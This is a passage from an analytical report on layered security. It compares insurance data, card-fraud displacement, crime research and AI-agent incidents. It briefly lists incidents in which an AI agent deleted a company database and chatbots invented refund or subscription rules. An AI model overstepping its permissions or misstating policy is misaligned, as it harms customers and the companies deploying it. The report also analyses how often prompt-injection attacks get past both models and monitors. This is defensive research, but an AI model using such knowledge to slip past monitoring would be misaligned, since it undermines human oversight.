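The ratios also cannot test layered defence. Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying them, because companies that have one protection tend to have others, so each ratio includes some of the other protections' effect. If the ten protections with the highest ratios were independent layers, a company with all ten would be about 2,000 times less likely to have a claim than a company with none.

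The ranking is also a poor guide to what to buy next. Tools that enforce secure settings on every machine had the highest ratio, 5.58, but 96% of the companies already had them. Fixing high-severity software flaws within a week had a ratio of only 2.19, and most companies could still adopt the practice because just 24% already did it.

### Separating cause from correlation

Companies often buy protection after an attack, which can make protection look useless or even harmful. Gandal, Moore and colleagues found this pattern in an official survey of Israeli companies (*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*). Before correction for timing, each additional protection was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance that the company had dealt with an attack in the past year.

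To estimate the effect of protection itself, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a company's chance of an incident only by changing how much protection it has. Their variable was whether a company had fully followed security guidance that the Israeli government issued in 2017. Of the 993 companies that knew about the guidance, 384 had fully followed it. After allowing for size, industry and internet use, they attributed the difference in incidents between the two groups to the difference in their protection.

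This correction reverses the sign, so that each of the 20 protections in the survey lowers the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For the riskiest companies, which are large, sell online and use cloud services, having 18 protections instead of 13 lowers the chance from 81% to 58%. Having all of six basic measures, such as strong passwords, prompt updates and encryption, lowers it from 80% to 42%.

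This is rare causal evidence that protection works, but it doesn't show whether the weakest-link or total-effort account is right. Gandal and colleagues fitted a straight line to the number of protections, which assumes that each one adds the same benefit, as in total effort. They also recorded only whether a company had all six basic measures, so a company with five is grouped with a company with none. The study therefore can't test whether those two companies are equally exposed, as a strict weakest link implies.

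One comparison hints at a weakest-link effect. Companies with all six basic measures had about five more protections overall than the rest. The straight-line fit links five more protections to a fall in incidents of about 23 points, while completing the basic set is linked to a fall of 38. The margins of error are larger than this difference. Both 95% ranges start at a slight increase in incidents, and they extend to a fall of 51 points for the five protections and 81 points for the full set.

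The result also depends on the assumption that the guidance worked only through the protections in the survey. If companies that followed it were also more careful in other ways, the estimates are too high. Gandal and colleagues identify an error in the opposite direction. Some companies probably followed the guidance because they had been attacked, which would make protection look less effective. They also had to include attempts that companies fought off in their count of incidents, and only about a tenth of the companies with incidents reported any harm.

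Few other studies try to isolate causes. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 field studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, and most only compare companies that have a protection with those that don't. Such comparisons can be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, 69% of companies with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom after a ransomware attack, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help anyone restore files, so the companies that use it are probably better prepared in general. Similarly, Marsh found that companies that rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious one, although the response begins only after a breach. Marsh's explanation is that planning leads companies to improve their other protections.

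Several findings in the review bear on the weakest link:

- **Login checks:** At Microsoft, multi-factor authentication reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but it came last of 11 protections when Marsh compared whole organisations. Attackers may have used accounts or routes that the checks didn't cover, as a weakest link would suggest. The organisations may also have faced more skilled attackers.
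- **Single gaps:** An insurer's customers with one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim. One gap therefore seems to matter, but attackers don't find and use every gap. They exploit only about 5% of known flaws.
- **Combined scores:** Scores that combine many security measurements generally predict incidents better than individual measurements do. If the worst gap decided everything, a company's lowest score should predict best. But an average also smooths out measurement errors, so this is only weak evidence for total effort.

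Reducing the attack surface, or closing entry points that a company doesn't need, had the most consistent support of any protection. It removes attack routes instead of defending them, much like taking away an agent's unnecessary permissions.

### When fraud moves elsewhere

The best-documented case of attackers changing routes is British bank card fraud. In 2005, chip and PIN became compulsory in Britain, which meant that cards had a chip that was hard to copy and customers had to enter a code instead of signing. The table shows recorded losses in millions of pounds. The figures up to 2008 are from Electronic Payments International, and those for 2012 are from Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*.

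| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, phone and mail order | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 245.8 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 42.1 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 55.2 |
| Cards stolen in the post | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Identity theft | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 32.1 |
| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 388.0 |

Chip and PIN would have looked like a success in 2006 but a failure in 2008. Between 2004 and 2006, online, phone and mail-order fraud rose by £61.9 million, while all other types of fraud fell by a total of £139.5 million. If chip and PIN caused the whole rise, criminals recovered 44% of what they had lost within two years. The true share is lower if online fraud would have grown anyway, and higher if some counterfeiting had already moved abroad.

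By 2007, much of the fraud on British cards had moved abroad. Criminals copied the cards' magnetic strips and used the copies in countries whose terminals didn't yet read chips. Fraud abroad rose by 77% that year to £207.6 million, according to Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*. Böhme and Moore use the case to illustrate their model of an attacker who moves to the next weakest link. They note that the banks correctly expected less fraud with stolen cards in Britain but didn't foresee how quickly criminals would change tactics.

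Counterfeit fraud began its lasting decline only in 2009, when it halved to £80.9 million, according to PYMNTS. The industry credits the spread of chip terminals abroad. This resembles a weakest link, since the British upgrade had reduced counterfeit fraud only briefly before terminals overseas closed the gap. However, fraud with lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell soon after 2005 and stayed low. Total card losses fell to £341 million in 2011, their lowest level in a decade, according to Action Fraud, Britain's fraud-reporting centre.

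Not all of the rise in online fraud was displacement, since online shopping was growing too. Between 2001 and 2008, online shopping grew by 524%, while losses from online, phone and mail-order fraud grew by 243%. The later fall in fraud may have been smaller than reported. Light Blue Touchpaper points out that the figures leave out customers whom banks refused to refund, and that some banks made customers liable for online payments confirmed with a password.

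Displacement on this scale would change the retailer's decision. Its monitor on customers' messages saves $400,000 a year if no attacker moves to the uploaded documents. If 44% of the attackers in the chat moved, it would save $224,000, which is less than its price of $250,000.

The United States switched to chips in 2015, with a different result. On one type of debit network, online and phone fraud rose from 2.1 cents per $100 in 2013 to 8.5 cents in 2015, before the change could have had much effect. It rose by less than 3 cents over the next two years and then fell, according to the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank. Criminals had little reason to switch to online and phone fraud, because they could still copy magnetic strips and use them in shops. Hayashi (2025) found in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* that the rate of counterfeit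 fraud hadn't fallen on the other main type of network. The banks that issued the cards lost less, but merchants and cardholders lost more.

A study that looked only at online fraud could have concluded that chips on American payment cards did not displace fraud from shops to online. That would have been true but misleading, because fraud in shops was still possible and chips had stopped little of it. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) reports that online fraud rates have since risen again and were still climbing in 2023.

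### How much crime moves?

Research on physical crime suggests that displacement is often limited. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks and lighting. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of 574 observations, while in 27% it also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't target. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was smaller on average than the original reduction.

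The 26% is the share of observations in which any crime moved, not the share of crime that moved, so a deployer can't use it to estimate how many attackers will switch routes. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) likewise found that concentrated policing was more likely to benefit nearby areas than to push crime into them.

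A large experiment in Colombia challenges that view. For *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign extra police patrols and city services among 1,919 streets for eight months. Random assignment makes the comparison much more reliable than those in most earlier evaluations. Crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets, and an earlier summary of the paper rules out a total reduction of more than 2–3%. Murder and rape may have fallen by 5% across the city. One interpretation is that crimes people plan for gain move more easily than crimes they commit in anger.

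Attacks on an AI agent are probably more like the planned crimes. A burglar has to travel and learn a new neighbourhood, but someone attacking the retailer's agent can switch from the chat to an uploaded document in minutes. Card fraud is therefore the better comparison, although AI attackers could switch more or less often than card thieves did.

### A weakest link between companies

The simulation by Hastings and Sethumadhavan models a different kind of displacement, in which money taken from weak companies pays for attacks on strong ones. The attackers choose victims at random and know only the average level of protection, so they don't search for the least protected company. Attacks cost money, but with no compulsory spending, the attackers collected enough ransoms to keep attacking, and the companies lost everything in all 100 runs.

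When each company had to spend at least 1% of its wealth on security per round, attackers survived on small, poorly protected companies long enough for the others to run out of money. With a 2% minimum, protection rose while the attackers were still poor, so they soon couldn't afford to attack and the companies kept a sizeable part of their wealth.

This is evidence that one company's weakness can hurt another, at least under the simulation's assumptions. It isn't evidence about weak links within a company, because each simulated company has a single number for its security, the chance that it stops an attack, and no separate controls or routes of attack. Before allowing for security that wears out, a company that spends 1% of its wealth on security has a 28% chance of stopping an attack. Spending 2% raises the chance to 52%, and 3% raises it to 71%. Hastings and Sethumadhavan therefore assume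 that a company's security spending has smooth, diminishing returns, and their model has no gap that could cancel the benefit of the company's other security.

The result between companies also depends on the simulation's setup. Hastings and Sethumadhavan say they favoured simplicity over strict realism. When they let companies' wealth grow by 1% or more per round, the companies outgrew their losses even though average protection fell to zero. A retailer could reasonably cite the simulation to argue for an industry-wide minimum, but not to decide whether to protect its chat or its documents first.

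### What AI incidents say about causes

Most incidents involving AI systems have several causes, which makes it hard to identify a weakest link from them. The table lists one measure that could have prevented each of the five failures whose costs appeared earlier.

| Incident | The AI system's error | A measure that could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Stated a false refund rule | Check answers against the published policy |
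| Deloitte Australia | Invented a quotation and references | Check every source before delivery |
| Moonwell | Helped write faulty pricing code | Test prices before release |
| PocketOS | Deleted the company's database | Deny the agent permission to delete it |
| Cursor | Invented a subscription rule | Check answers against the published policy |

A more reliable model might also have prevented any of the five incidents. Someone could therefore classify all five as model failures, or attribute four to missing checks and the fifth to excessive permissions. Neither count would identify the weakest protection, because when several layers protect against the same harm, an incident happens only if all of them fail.

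None of the five cases began with an attack, so they can't show whether attackers look for the weakest point. Five cases from the news also can't show how common accidents are. Companies have reasons to keep successful attacks quiet, while a false answer to a customer can spread on social media within hours.

Counting the protections that breached companies lacked also doesn't show whether those protections matter, because companies without incidents may lack them just as often. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74% of organisations said they give agents more privileges than necessary. If a breach report found excessive privileges at 74% of the companies with AI incidents, that rate would be no higher than elsewhere. Researchers would also need to study companies that had no incident. IBM's annual sample can't supply this comparison, because every company in it had a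 breach.

### Do models and monitors fail on the same attacks?

The chance that an attack gets past both a model and a monitor is the product of their separate failure rates only if they fail independently. Testing this requires measuring, on the same attacks, how often the model fails, how often the monitor misses, and how often both happen together. Anthropic's coding tests with the stronger attacker come close to this, since they measure each model's failure rate with and without the check for hidden instructions.

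| | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed against the model alone | 19.47% | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Attacks that succeed with the check added | 15.76% | 12.80% | 18.21% |
| Share of the model's failures that the check misses | 81% | 23% | 20% |

In the last row, Sonnet 5's share is roughly four times as high as the other models'. If failures were independent, all the shares would be roughly the same.

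The check's miss rate across all attacks is missing, but the results for Opus 5 put it between 18.21% and 27.28%. The lower figure is the share of attacks that got past both Opus 5 and the check. The upper figure adds the 9.07% that Opus 5 resisted, in case the check would have missed all of them.

Assuming that the same range applies to the other models, it gives a prediction for each combination:

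| | If failures are independent | If failures overlap completely | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 with the check | 10–16% | 18–27% | 12.80% |
| Sonnet 5 with the check | 4–5% | 18–19% | 15.76% |

The results for Fable 5.1 fit the assumption that the model and the check fail independently. The results for Sonnet 5 are much closer to complete overlap, where every attack that beats the stronger of the two also beats the weaker. The combination is then only as good as its stronger part, which is the best-shot rule, the opposite of a weakest link. A plausible reason is that Sonnet 5 resists the easy attacks on its own, so most of the attacks that beat it also get past the check.

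The calculation treats the attacks on each model as equally hard for the check to detect, but the attacker could have adapted its methods to each model. The tests also used only 40 scenarios, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the overlap.

Overlap between two layers' failures matters less when one layer is very weak. In Anthropic's test of human reviewers, people missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the automatic monitor missed 11%. About 9.5% of the commands would get past both if their failures were independent, and 11% would if the reviewers missed every command the monitor missed. Adding those reviewers to the monitor would make little difference either way.

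### A study that would settle the matter

A convincing study would need to test layers and routes separately, because a company can have overlapping layers on one route while its overall safety is still limited by its least protected route.

Layers are the easier part to study. Researchers would run the same hazards, including ordinary accidents as well as attacks, through the model alone, the monitor alone, and then both together. They would record the result of each case, not only the averages. As in the retailer's earlier test of its monitor, about 500 cases would usually be enough for a model that fails in 4% of hazards. The researchers would repeat the test on several models, since Anthropic's results suggest that the answer varies by model.

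To study how attackers choose between routes, researchers would need to let them choose freely. They could run a paid competition and randomly assign attackers to four versions of the same agent: one with no monitor, one with a monitor on messages, one with a monitor on documents, and one with both. If attackers switch routes freely, protecting one route will leave the total number of successful attacks unchanged. If nobody switches, each monitor will reduce the total by the number of attacks it stops on its own route. Results in between would show how much switching occurs. Charging attackers for each attempt, and varying the price by route, would show how strongly a higher price discourages switching.

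Competitors may not behave like criminals, so the last step would be a trial with real companies. An insurer or cloud provider could offer a monitor to its customers in stages and choose at random which companies get no coverage, half coverage or full coverage first. Suppose 5% of unprotected companies have a serious incident each year. The trial would then need about 7,500 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% reduction from half coverage, which is roughly the reduction Marsh's figures for laptops imply. Investigators would also have to look for incidents the same way at every company. Otherwise, the companies with monitors would find more of their own failures and appear less safe.
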